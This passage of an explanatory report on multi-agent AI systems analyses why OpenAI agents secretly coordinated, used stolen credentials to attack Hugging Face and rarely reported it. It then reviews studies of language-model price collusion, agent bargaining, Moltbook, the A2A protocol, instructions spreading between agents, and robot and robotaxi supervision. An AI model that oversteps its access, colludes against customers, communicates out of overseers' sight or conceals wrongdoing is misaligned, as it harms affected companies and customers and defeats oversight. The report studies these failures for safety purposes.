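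Agents may also have taken other agents' messages as instructions. Wijk and colleagues raise this possibility, and OpenAI lists messages from peers among the causes of the incident. A language model has to judge from its context who is addressing it and with what authority. The July agents had only the text on the board, without the labels that Claude Code adds to messages from other agents. One agent that agreed to a risky experiment wrote, "We should obey collective." Another found useful credentials and reasoned that it could use them because nobody on the board had posted a HOLD.

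This explanation also has limits. Three-quarters of the sampled agents that joined had no assignment, and the founder had nobody to follow when it posted its first message. Agents also refused requests, delayed and bargained, which they probably wouldn't have done if they treated every message as an order.

OpenAI attributes much of the cooperation to habits from training. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, normally through an official messaging tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own channels. When they succeeded this way, training made the behaviour more likely. In one of the training runs OpenAI examined, unauthorised communication did not become much more common, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, increased sharply.

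The habit seems to have begun by accident. Some agents left notes in shared systems as a memory aid or to test something, and others found the notes and concluded that other agents were there. In May, an agent that needed a missing file wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. OpenAI erased this message board on 6 July when it replaced the shared service, so later agents could not have learned from its messages. Yet they had a new board within two days, which suggests that some trace of the habit had stayed in the model's weights.

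The notes on the German-speaking developers' wiki also fit this explanation, since collusion.wiki reports about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and its researchers believe this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. Still, capable agents might think of leaving notes without any such training.

Habits learned in training could also have produced any of the other motives. If OpenAI scored teams on their shared result, its models might have learned to treat the group's success as their own and share information freely, like the agents with a shared reward in Jha and colleagues' number task.

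A combination of these explanations is most likely. The agents' wish to pass gave them a goal, and training made them ready to pursue it with others. Instructions from peers probably mattered for the quarter of joiners that had assignments. Some concern for peers, or a trained habit that looks the same from outside, seems necessary to explain why agents ran experiments that could not help them.

Researchers could separate these causes with a controlled experiment. They could give an agent information that would help a peer, make sharing it a disadvantage to the agent, and see whether the agent shares it when nobody asks. In other runs, the peer could ask politely or order the agent to share it. They could also vary whether the peer is a copy of the same model and whether the agent gains anything if the peer succeeds. If agents helped only after an order, obedience would be the better explanation.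 If they helped without being asked and had nothing to gain, that would suggest concern for peers or a general habit of helping.

### What they would not do, and whom they did not tell

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using its stolen access.

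In the clearest case of restraint, an agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for permission to use it. It worried that this could be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email for that reason, and the first agent obeyed. Judging by its name, the agent that objected had also found the login details and the weakness in Hugging Face's systems. It seems to have treated deceiving a person as more serious than breaking into a company's computers.

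The episode also shows that agents had come to use the board to get permission. They asked one another whether an action was acceptable when they could have left that decision to OpenAI. Asking other agents could stop an agent from acting on a bad idea, but only if the agents that answered had better judgement about that action.

Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that thought about alerting people to the cheating or the attack. They found between three and six, and none of them followed through. One reasoned that it was not its task to report exposed credentials. Others saw no way to contact anyone, although they did not look for one. The agent with the email account evidently could have written to people, even if it had no right to use the account. In another case, an agent found a secret key in some records and called for urgent action, but addressed its warning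 to the board.

The agents that stayed silent mostly wrote that they did so because of the limits of their task or because they had no one to contact, so they may not have been protecting one another. Staying silent and joining in can also have different causes, since Zarov and colleagues' model stopped reporting a simulated cyberattack but still refused to join it.

### Is "swarm" the right word?

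News reports often describe the July agents as a swarm. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, AI safety researcher David Krueger compares such a group to a colony of bees, which he says has a "hivemind" and might even be better seen as a single mind. The comparison partly fits. Most of the July agents ran on the same model, understood one another's shorthand and joined ongoing work with little hesitation. Like bees, they could divide tasks without a central leader.

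But describing the agents as a single mind leaves out much of what happened. Each agent had its own task, budget and context. Agents argued over holds, overwrote one another's files and tried to get out of promises, and at least one refused to join the attack. They needed mailboxes and signatures because they did not share one memory. "Swarm" fits the July agents well if it means only a large group of agents that divide work among themselves, but the evidence does not support using it to imply a common will.

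The agents' own vocabulary can mislead in a similar way. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that the agents "sacrificed their own" and that one was asked to accept "permadeath". The agents used "permadeath" to mean that an experiment might permanently end the volunteer's chance of passing its task. The model's weights were unaffected, and other copies kept running. Giving up a test task to help others is still worth explaining, but it tells us little about whether an AI system would accept its own destruction.

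Talk of a swarm can also draw attention away from the people who set up the conditions in which the agents made their choices. OpenAI gave the agents tasks that some of them could not solve, allowed them a lot of time, removed their usual restrictions and connected them all to the same service. It had also trained the research model to persist and collaborate.

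## What happens when agents working for different people meet?

The July agents all belonged to one company, and most of them shared the goal of finding a way to pass their tests. Agents with different owners often have different goals, and the public may not want them to cooperate at all. Hammond and colleagues sort failures in groups of agents into three kinds. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach one result although another available result would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that people did not want, for example between sellers whose customers rely on them to compete.

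### How each failure comes about

Suppose an American hospital's agent orders masks for 03/04, meaning 4 March, and a British supplier's agent reads this as 3 April. Both agents are working towards on-time delivery, but the masks arrive a month late. Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors for failures like this, and two apply here. One is information asymmetry, because each agent has information about its own date format but not the other's. The other is selection pressure, meaning anything in training or in users' choices that favours some behaviour over others. Here it has made each agent good at dealing with partners from its own country. Hammond and colleagues link the same two factors to an experiment in which driving models trained on two countries' rules failed to clear the road for emergency vehicles.

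A third factor, the difficulty of making commitments that others can trust, often leads to conflict. In the GovSim simulations, language-model agents fished in a shared lake, grazed a common pasture or managed industrial pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. An agent can't be sure that the others will hold back, so if it catches fewer fish, it may just leave more for them. Selection pressure makes this worse if owners keep whichever agents bring in the most fish.

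How much agents cooperate also depends on the model they run on. In another experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, successful strategies passed from one generation of agents to the next. Agents running on Claude cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. Those running on GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those running on Gemini were often below 60%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking may have changed.

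The best example of collusion comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Where two stations competed, adoption raised their margins by 28%. Selection pressure contributes to collusion because stations keep software that earns them more. Hammond and colleagues also name emergent agency, in which a group acts as if it had a goal that none of its members has. Each algorithm adjusts only its own station's prices, but together they can keep prices high across the local market.

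Two more factors explain how a small problem can become a large one. Network effects spread a change from one agent to many others, and destabilising dynamics make the agents' reactions amplify one another. Both played a part in the crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies found that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The last factor, multi-agent security, covers attacks that exploit the connections between agents.

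### A pricing game

Two sellers can keep prices high without exchanging messages. Suppose each chooses a high or a low price in every round and earns the following amounts.

| | B charges the high price | B charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| A charges the high price | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 14 |
| A charges the low price | A earns 14, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

In a single round, A earns more by charging the low price whatever B does. If B charges the high price, A earns 14 instead of 10, and if B charges the low price, A earns 6 instead of 2. The same is true for B, so both charge the low price and earn 6 each.

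Now suppose they meet round after round, and each charges the high price until the other undercuts it, then charges the low price forever. A seller that undercuts gains 4 at once, because it earns 14 instead of 10. It then loses 4 in every later round, because it earns 6 instead of 10. How much those losses matter depends on δ, the value of the next round compared with the present one. δ is less than 1 if the owner prefers to have money now, or if the market might close before the next round. The later losses are worth

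4δ + 4δ² + 4δ³ + … = 4δ / (1 − δ).

The later loss from undercutting equals the immediate gain of 4 when δ is 0.5, so high prices can last if the next round is worth at least half as much as the present one. If δ is 0.8, the loss is 16. If δ is 0.4, the loss is only about 2.7, so a seller will undercut.

To follow this strategy, each seller only needs to know the other's last price, which it can see. Banning communication between them would therefore make no difference.

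However, the calculation shows only that high prices can last, not that sellers will reach them. Low prices can last too, because if both sellers always charge the low price, neither can do better by changing its price alone. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, point out that the theory of repeated games doesn't determine which outcome real sellers will reach. Researchers have to run experiments to find out.

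### What language-model sellers do

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and could leave notes for its next turn. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning retaliation or price wars or revealing that its competitor was a program.

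The researchers compared the results with the competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. They ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above that level. The first prompt repeated the importance of profit, and the firms together earned almost as much as a monopoly would. The second added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, and it led to lower prices than the first. An owner could easily choose between these wordings without realising that the choice affects what customers pay.

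Fish and colleagues read the agents' plans to find out why prices stayed high. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent set substantially higher prices after this change, so concern about price wars can raise prices.

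The agents also tended to cut their prices after the other firm did, then raise them again over several rounds. This retaliation is milder than the permanent retaliation in the pricing game, but it can still keep prices high. If both sellers return to the high price after two low rounds, an undercutter gains 4 and loses 4δ + 4δ². High prices can then last if δ is at least about 0.62, instead of 0.5. Fish and colleagues report that their main results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

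Bichler and colleagues used a market where high prices are harder to maintain, because all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Most ordinary pricing algorithms ended up charging close to cost. Language models did too when they saw a summary of their own results and chose a new mix of prices every 25 or 50 rounds. When they instead saw both sellers' past prices and chose a single price each round, their prices stayed well above cost.

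The researchers then changed one feature at a time in a market like the one Fish and colleagues used. Choosing a mix of prices instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the other seller's price, or replacing the full price history with a summary, lowered prices the most. This fits the pricing game, since a seller that can't see another's price can't reliably punish it for undercutting. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each version had only five runs and the results varied widely. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an authority checking such agents would have to examine the information they receive, as well as the model and the prompt.

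Real competitors will probably not use identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prices stay high when agents differ. The researchers used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and made them patient or impatient by prompting them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period. Some also competed against agents that used Q-learning, an older method that learns the value of each price by trial and error.

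| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data and one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
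| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most kinds of difference lowered prices. In the pricing game, unequal data can do this because a seller may notice undercutting one round late. The undercutter then gains 4 in two rounds before the retaliation begins, and high prices require δ to be at least about 0.71. The result for three sellers is more surprising, because more competitors should make high prices harder to maintain, though the three agents did take longer than two to settle on a price.

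Differences in model size barely affected the final price. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it, so governments can't assume that competition between strong and weak models will protect customers.

Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because whether any of this is legally collusion is a separate question. The result might please the sellers' owners, but not their customers. Evidence from real markets is limited. The German petrol stations used simpler algorithms, and Keppo and colleagues note that margins there rose only when all the local competitors had adopted them. Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares, but there is little public data on language-model pricing because it is so new. The evidence that language models raise prices has so far come from laboratory markets.

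### Agents that bargain for their owners

Agents in a negotiation can talk, but they have reasons to withhold information. Suppose a bicycle is worth $40 to its owner, and the buyer's limit is either $60 or $100, with equal probability. If the seller's agent asks $60, it always sells and gains $20. If it asks $100, it gains $60 but sells only half the time, for an average gain of $30. An agent that can name only one final price should therefore ask $100. Half the time there will be no sale, even though any price between $40 and $60 would have benefited both the seller and the buyer. The buyer's agent could say that its limit is $60, but a buyer with a limit of $100 would have reason to claim the same. Hammond and colleagues point out that more capable agents won't necessarily solve this problem, because it comes from the agents' incentives.

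Researchers can study how agents bargain in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation in which agents for synthetic customers and businesses search for one another, ask questions, negotiate and pay. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded people's real belongings.

Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted offers and bargained in the company's Slack workspace without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. Participants rated the deals at around 4 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

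The agents sometimes had too little information about their owners. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The agent had acted loyally and correctly guessed what he liked, but a short interview had not covered what he owned.

### Does a stronger model gain at a weaker one's expense?

Anthropic secretly ran the same market four times, and only the deals from one run counted. In two of the runs, all agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Many items sold in more than one run, so the researchers could compare prices for the same item.

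| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | about 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Owners' rating of fairness (4 is fair to both) | 4.05, against 4.06 for Haiku |

These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. For a folding bicycle that needed repairs, an Opus agent got $65 and a Haiku agent got $38 from the same buyer. In any one sale, the buyer loses whatever the seller gains from a higher price, so the stronger model gained at the other side's expense. But the extra deals can benefit both owners, because those sales would not otherwise have happened.

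The owners did not seem to notice the difference when they saw the results of all four runs without knowing which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Some may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. In an ordinary market, owners would not see what another agent might have achieved for them.

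Telling an agent to bargain hard did not make up for having a weaker model. Sellers who asked for aggressive negotiation got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit for sellers, and aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less. With 69 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered and had little reason to cheat one another, so we can learn little from it about how a weak agent would fare against a dishonest one.

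A stronger agent does not always take profit from the other seller. In Keppo and colleagues' market, the larger and smaller models kept prices high together, at their customers' expense. In Bichler and colleagues' market, language-model agents competing with ordinary pricing algorithms earned 71% to 72% of the combined profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting algorithms that learned more slowly. This undercutting helped customers. But one simple, quick-learning algorithm, which used information about the other seller's prices, beat a language model by keeping its price just below the model's, and earned 71% of the combined profit.

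### Do agents cooperate on Moltbook?

In these markets, researchers gave the agents a reason to deal with each other. Moltbook is a forum where agents belonging to many owners post, comment and join communities while people watch. Meta bought it in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). The agents there have no common task, so the forum might show whether they start to cooperate without one.

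Agents on Moltbook sometimes coordinate, but usually only briefly. *MoltGraph* (2026) tracks Moltbook's agents, posts and comments over time, and 98.33% of the episodes of coordination its researchers detected lasted less than 24 hours. Even a short episode could affect which posts other agents see, but this is much more limited than working together on a project.

Activity is also very uneven. In the same dataset, the top 1% of agents accounted for 29% of engagement. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10% received nearly half of all incoming interactions, and that the best-connected agents mostly interacted with poorly connected ones. This looks more like a few popular accounts with large audiences than a set of teams. Total interactions grew with network size about as they do in human networks, so a busy forum is not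 by itself evidence of cooperation.

*Governance by Design* (2026) gives a cooperation rate of 6.7% and suggests that a rate above 50% would show a robust ability to cooperate. Any such figure depends heavily on what counts as cooperation. The paper also warns that much of the research on Moltbook has not been peer reviewed, and that the forum's feed may make agents seem to interact more than they do.

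It is also hard to tell which posts were the agents' own idea. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), a paper about separating human influence from the agents' own behaviour, cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Owners can also tell their agents what to post.

The July agents, by contrast, kept joint projects going for days, but they were all trying to pass similar tests, which gave them a reason to depend on one another. Moltbook's agents usually have no such reason, which may explain much of the difference. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about what agents with different owners would do if they could gain by working together.

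### What a common protocol settles

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different companies find and contact one another. Each agent publishes a file called an agent card, which lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Messages have a common format for text, files and other data. Each job has an identifier and a status, such as working, waiting for input, completed or failed, so the agents can keep track of jobs that take hours or days.

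Suppose an office's agent needs 200 chairs. It finds a furniture seller's agent from its card and sends a request. The seller's agent offers a 30% discount and later changes the order's status to "completed". Both agents have used the protocol correctly, but the office still can't be sure it will get its chairs.

"Completed" may not be true, because the seller's agent could be lying or mistaken, and the protocol provides no way to check the warehouse. Agents can also make false statements without apparently planning to deceive. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with an employee's dog said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects it was imitating a person chatting online.

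The login can show that the agent belongs to the seller, but not that the seller authorized it to give a 30% discount. The July agents' signatures had a similar weakness. Hammond and colleagues note that the law on contracts made by AI agents, and on who is responsible for harm the agents cause, is still underdeveloped.

The office also can't tell from the protocol whether its own agent is acting in its interest. The agent might favour sellers that pay its developer, or tell the other side the most the office would pay. The office would have trouble noticing either if it saw only the finished deal, just as the people represented by Haiku didn't notice that they got worse prices.

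Hammond and colleagues suggest giving each agent a unique identifier so that it can build a reputation, as sellers do on online marketplaces. This would help most with agents that trade often, because an agent that plans to cheat once and disappear has less to lose from a bad reputation.

### Errors and instructions that spread

The easier it is for agents to exchange messages, the more easily mistakes can pass between them. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested how many factual questions it could answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers with each rewrite is enough to produce this drop. A newer model would probably lose less, but even small losses add up when information passes through many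 agents. An owner whose agent is last in the chain may see a fluent text with no sign of what has changed.

Harmful instructions can spread in the same way. An agent may read one in a message, treat it as part of its task and pass it on to other agents. Hammond and colleagues describe simulations with up to a million agents in which such an instruction spread through ordinary contact. If every affected agent passes the instruction to one new agent per round, the number of affected agents doubles each round and reaches a million in about 20 rounds.

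Real networks may slow this down, since agents do not all meet and some will ignore the instruction. But many agents with different owners run on the same few models, so an instruction that works on one agent is likely to work on many others. An owner can check their own agent carefully and still have little idea what the agents it deals with have read.

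## What changes when the agents are robots or vehicles?

Software agents can avoid interfering with each other by working on separate copies of a task, but two robots in a warehouse have to share one floor. Each robot sees only part of it, because shelves and other robots block its view. The machines also keep moving while messages are delayed. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres during a quarter-second delay. Mistakes can also injure people, and an operator can't reverse an injury the way they can restore an overwritten file from a backup.

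### Which robot does which job

Suppose two robots have to do one job each, and the table shows how many minutes each pairing takes.

| | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 4 | 6 |
| Robot B | 5 | 9 |

The quickest pairing is robot A with job 1. If a program chooses that first, B has to do job 2, and the total is 4 + 9 = 13 minutes. The best assignment gives job 2 to A and job 1 to B, for a total of 6 + 5 = 11 minutes, because A is 3 minutes faster than B on job 2 but only 1 minute faster on job 1. If the robots work at the same time, they also finish both jobs in 6 minutes instead of 9.

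There are over 3.6 million ways to assign ten jobs to ten robots, one job each. Efficient algorithms can find the best assignment without checking every one, but a central program that uses such an algorithm needs up-to-date times from every robot.

An auction lets the robots divide the work themselves, and each needs to estimate only its own times. In the simplest version, every robot bids its estimated time for a job, and the lowest bid wins. This can repeat the mistake above. If job 1 is auctioned first, A's bid of 4 beats B's bid of 5, and B has to take job 2.

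Adding a time penalty to contested jobs solves the problem. Suppose job 1 carries a penalty of 3 minutes, and each robot picks the job with the lowest sum of time and penalty. For A, job 1 now comes to 7 minutes and job 2 to 6, so A picks job 2. For B, job 1 comes to 8 minutes and job 2 to 9, so B picks job 1. Any penalty between 2 and 4 minutes has this effect, and the robots can find one by raising the penalty on a job while more than one of them still picks it. But they have to receive each other's bids, and if a bid arrives late, two robots may set off for the same job.

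### Two bodies in one place

The robots then have to reach their jobs without colliding. *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) models a warehouse floor as a grid. A program plans one robot's route, records in a shared table which cell the robot will occupy at each moment, and then plans the next robot's route around those entries. The table also records moves between cells, because two robots swapping places between neighbouring cells would collide on the way even though they were never due in the same cell at the same moment.

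A timetable helps only if the robots keep to it. When one runs late, others have to wait for it, which can end in deadlock, where each robot waits for another to move and none can. For example, two robots might enter a narrow aisle from opposite ends and meet in the middle. One has to back out, but it can't if a third robot has followed it in.

A lock on the whole aisle, like the lock in the stock count, would prevent this by admitting one robot at a time, but it wastes space. Suppose a robot takes 30 seconds to drive through, and robots going the same way can safely follow one another 5 seconds apart. Three robots would then need 40 seconds without the lock and 90 seconds with it.

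### Drivers with different rules

Vehicles without a common timetable depend on conventions, such as which way to move for an ambulance. Hammond and colleagues tested what happens when two vehicles have learned different conventions. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. In a simulation, an ambulance came up behind the two vehicles on a two-lane road. A separate model described the scene in words, and each driving model chose an action such as "move to right lane" or "maintain speed".

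The two vehicles blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies of GPT-3.5 without the extra training.

The researchers describe this as a simple experiment that may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous steering. They do not report a test with two models trained on the same country's rules, so the extra training might have caused some of the failures. Real cars in one country should all follow that country's rules, so a similar clash is more likely over things the law leaves open, such as which car reverses out of a narrow street when two companies' cars meet.

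### What a partner is able to do

A robot may work out what its partner wants without knowing what the partner can physically do. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who leaves a bulky object for a household robot to carry. The person may prefer another job or may be unable to lift the object. The reason matters for the next task, because a robot shouldn't plan on help that its partner can't give.

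Their program represents a partner as a list of abilities, each present or absent, such as being able to pick up a plate. After a shared task, it generates many possible lists, simulates how the pair would have done the task under each one, and keeps the lists that produce something close to what happened. If 80 of 100 remaining lists include the ability to pick up plates, the program gives that ability a probability of 80%. The estimate is still useful when the pair starts a new task, because abilities carry over. The Bayesian methods for the cooking games mostly estimated a partner's strategy or current job instead.

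Tisnikar and colleagues tested this in a simulated flat, using 20 abilities. The simulated person could overrule the robot whenever their plans conflicted. At first, the person overruled the robot on about 75% of actions. Over five tasks, the share fell below 5% when the person could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom, and below 30% when the person was more capable. Some of the remaining corrections concerned only the order of the work.

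Real people were harder to model. In 225 recordings of 15 people playing a cooking game, the players often did not follow the route that the program considered best, so the program could wrongly conclude that a player lacked an ability. Comparing each recording with several reasonable routes substantially improved its estimates of the players' abilities. The program analysed the recordings only afterwards, so the study does not show how well it would work with a person in real time, and no physical robot took part.

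Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025), in *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork*, also worked in simulation, with up to three agents and a simulated person doing household jobs. Each agent predicts its teammates' next actions from clues such as where they stand, which way they face and what they hold. It combines these predictions with physical rules, such as not being able to hold more than two objects or take food from a closed fridge. If the predictions keep failing, the agent switches to another model of that teammate or revises the one it has. Dodampegama and Sridharan report that combining rules and predictions worked much better than using either alone. Every agent received its teammates' positions and the results of their actions automatically, but a robot in a real home would have to work these out from its own sensors.

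### Machines already at work

Warehouses provide the strongest evidence from large groups of real machines. Amazon had deployed hundreds of thousands of robots in its warehouses by 2025, according to *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper about models that predict how such fleets move. These models could eventually help forecast congestion and choose routes.

*From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (2026) gives measurements from a working warehouse with 100 robots of different types. Every 10 seconds, a central program checks the state of each robot, updates the unfinished part of its route, resolves new conflicts and authorises the next stretch. Planning the routes took 0.7 to 1.8 seconds per round, plus some time to authorise them. The robots completed about 30,000 tasks over several days.

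A central program can also adapt to traffic. *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations* (Tokekar, Benosman and colleagues, 2026) studied warehouses where robots move whole shelves. Other shelves often block the one a robot needs. Robots can take the blocking shelves elsewhere, which adds traffic to the lanes, or shuffle them within the block, which takes longer. The software keeps making small changes to the settings that control this choice and measures the effect on the amount of work completed. It increased that amount by 5.0% on average, and by 8.4% when conditions kept changing. The researchers varied the map and the size of the fleet, which suggests they used a simulation.

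Adding robots brings less benefit if they crowd one another. In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), which appears to use simulations, a fleet of eight robots completed 16.9 orders per robot per hour, while a fleet of 65 completed 11.9. The larger fleet had about eight times as many robots but completed only about 5.7 times as many orders. However, the two fleets worked in different layouts, and a fleet of 32 in another layout did worst, with 9.5 orders per robot per hour, so crowding may not explain the whole difference.

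Hammond and colleagues describe automated warehouses as highly controlled settings that avoid the most severe risks of multi-agent systems. We can't infer from warehouse results how well robots would coordinate in a home or on a street.

The best-known attempts to have humanoid robots adapt to one another are demonstrations. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two of the company's robots tidy a bedroom in under two minutes and make the bed together. They have no central planner and send no messages. Each infers from its cameras what the other is about to do. Making the bed is difficult because pulling one side of the comforter changes what the other robot is holding. Both robots run the same trained model, so the video does not show whether either could work with an unfamiliar robot. Figure gives no success rate and does not say how many attempts it made.

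The British company Humanoid took the opposite approach. Its KinetIQ system uses one central program to assign tasks to a whole fleet, according to TechRider's *Un „creier” AI permite roboților umanoizi să lucreze împreună*. In the company's video, wheeled robots pack groceries in a warehouse and a two-legged robot unpacks them after delivery. The robots pass work to one another but do not handle the same object at the same time.

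Factory results are more precise but give less evidence about teamwork. 24 Chasa's *Хуманоидни роботи вече работят в китайски завод за електроника* reports that four AgiBot humanoids completed an eight-hour shift at a tablet factory in China, checking 310 devices an hour with a success rate above 99.9%. It does not describe any task that two of the robots did together.

Public discussion of military groups is less informative. An opinion article in War on the Rocks urges defence ministries to act before swarms of AI agents enter chains of command. It relies mainly on the July attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents had no bodies, and gives no measurements from groups of drones. Hammond and colleagues mention AI systems that recommend actions to commanders in battle, which also differ from drones that coordinate their own movements.

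### One person for many machines

Robotaxis show how people supervise a large fleet on public roads. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one for every 43 cars, although not every car will be on the road at once. A car requests advice when its software cannot determine what to do, and the software can reject the advice. The assistants do not watch the cars continuously or drive them.

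Even a quick answer is based on the scene as it was slightly earlier. The table shows the delays that the companies reported to Senator Edward J. Markey's office for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and how far a car would travel during each delay at 50 km/h.

| Company and connection | One-way delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, usual | 100–140 ms | 1.4–1.9 m |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | 2.1 m |
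| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.8 m |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | 3.5 m |
| Motional, from car to staff | 300 ms | 4.2 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 4.6 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 6.9 m |

These figures leave out the time a person needs to understand the scene and decide. A remote assistant therefore can't prevent a crash half a second away, so the car has to brake on its own. Remote assistance suits a car that has already stopped or can safely wait.

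Human assistants can also make mistakes. The companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from an assistant. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so outsiders can't work out how many cars one person can safely support.

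A ratio of 70 assistants to 3,000 cars works only if the cars need help at different times. If each car sends one question an hour and each answer takes a minute, the assistants receive 50 questions a minute and can answer 70. But if 600 cars in one city send a question in the same minute, the last will wait almost nine minutes, and it may need help again at the next junction.

Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests at once that the answers were late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion, according to a Waymo statement quoted in Insurance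 Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the company's software and staff treat each car as independent. A human assistant who answers one car's question correctly may still not free it, because the car that has to move first is in another assistant's queue.

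San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, says at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. A city official testified that police had to help clear cars from at least four intersections and that one of her staff spent nearly an hour on hold with Waymo, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

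Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo eventually told the whole fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Waymo then announced an update to help the cars cross dark intersections more decisively. Fewer requests for human help should mean shorter queues, but the cars will make more of these decisions without a person.

### When a machine stops

An emergency stop is the simplest form of supervision, but stopping isn't always safe. Cutting the power stops a wheeled warehouse robot where it is, but a humanoid may fall over and a drone will drop out of the air. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. Police attributed this to a system malfunction and reported no injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some passengers were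 afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated road, with traffic passing on both sides.

Many robotaxis pull over if they lose contact with their remote staff. That is safer than stopping in a lane, but the car has to find a suitable place without help. In some fleets, staff can move a stopped car remotely. Tesla's staff can drive one at up to 10 miles per hour, according to Markey's office. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some Waymo staff can prompt a car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, but Waymo said in February that they had done so only in training.

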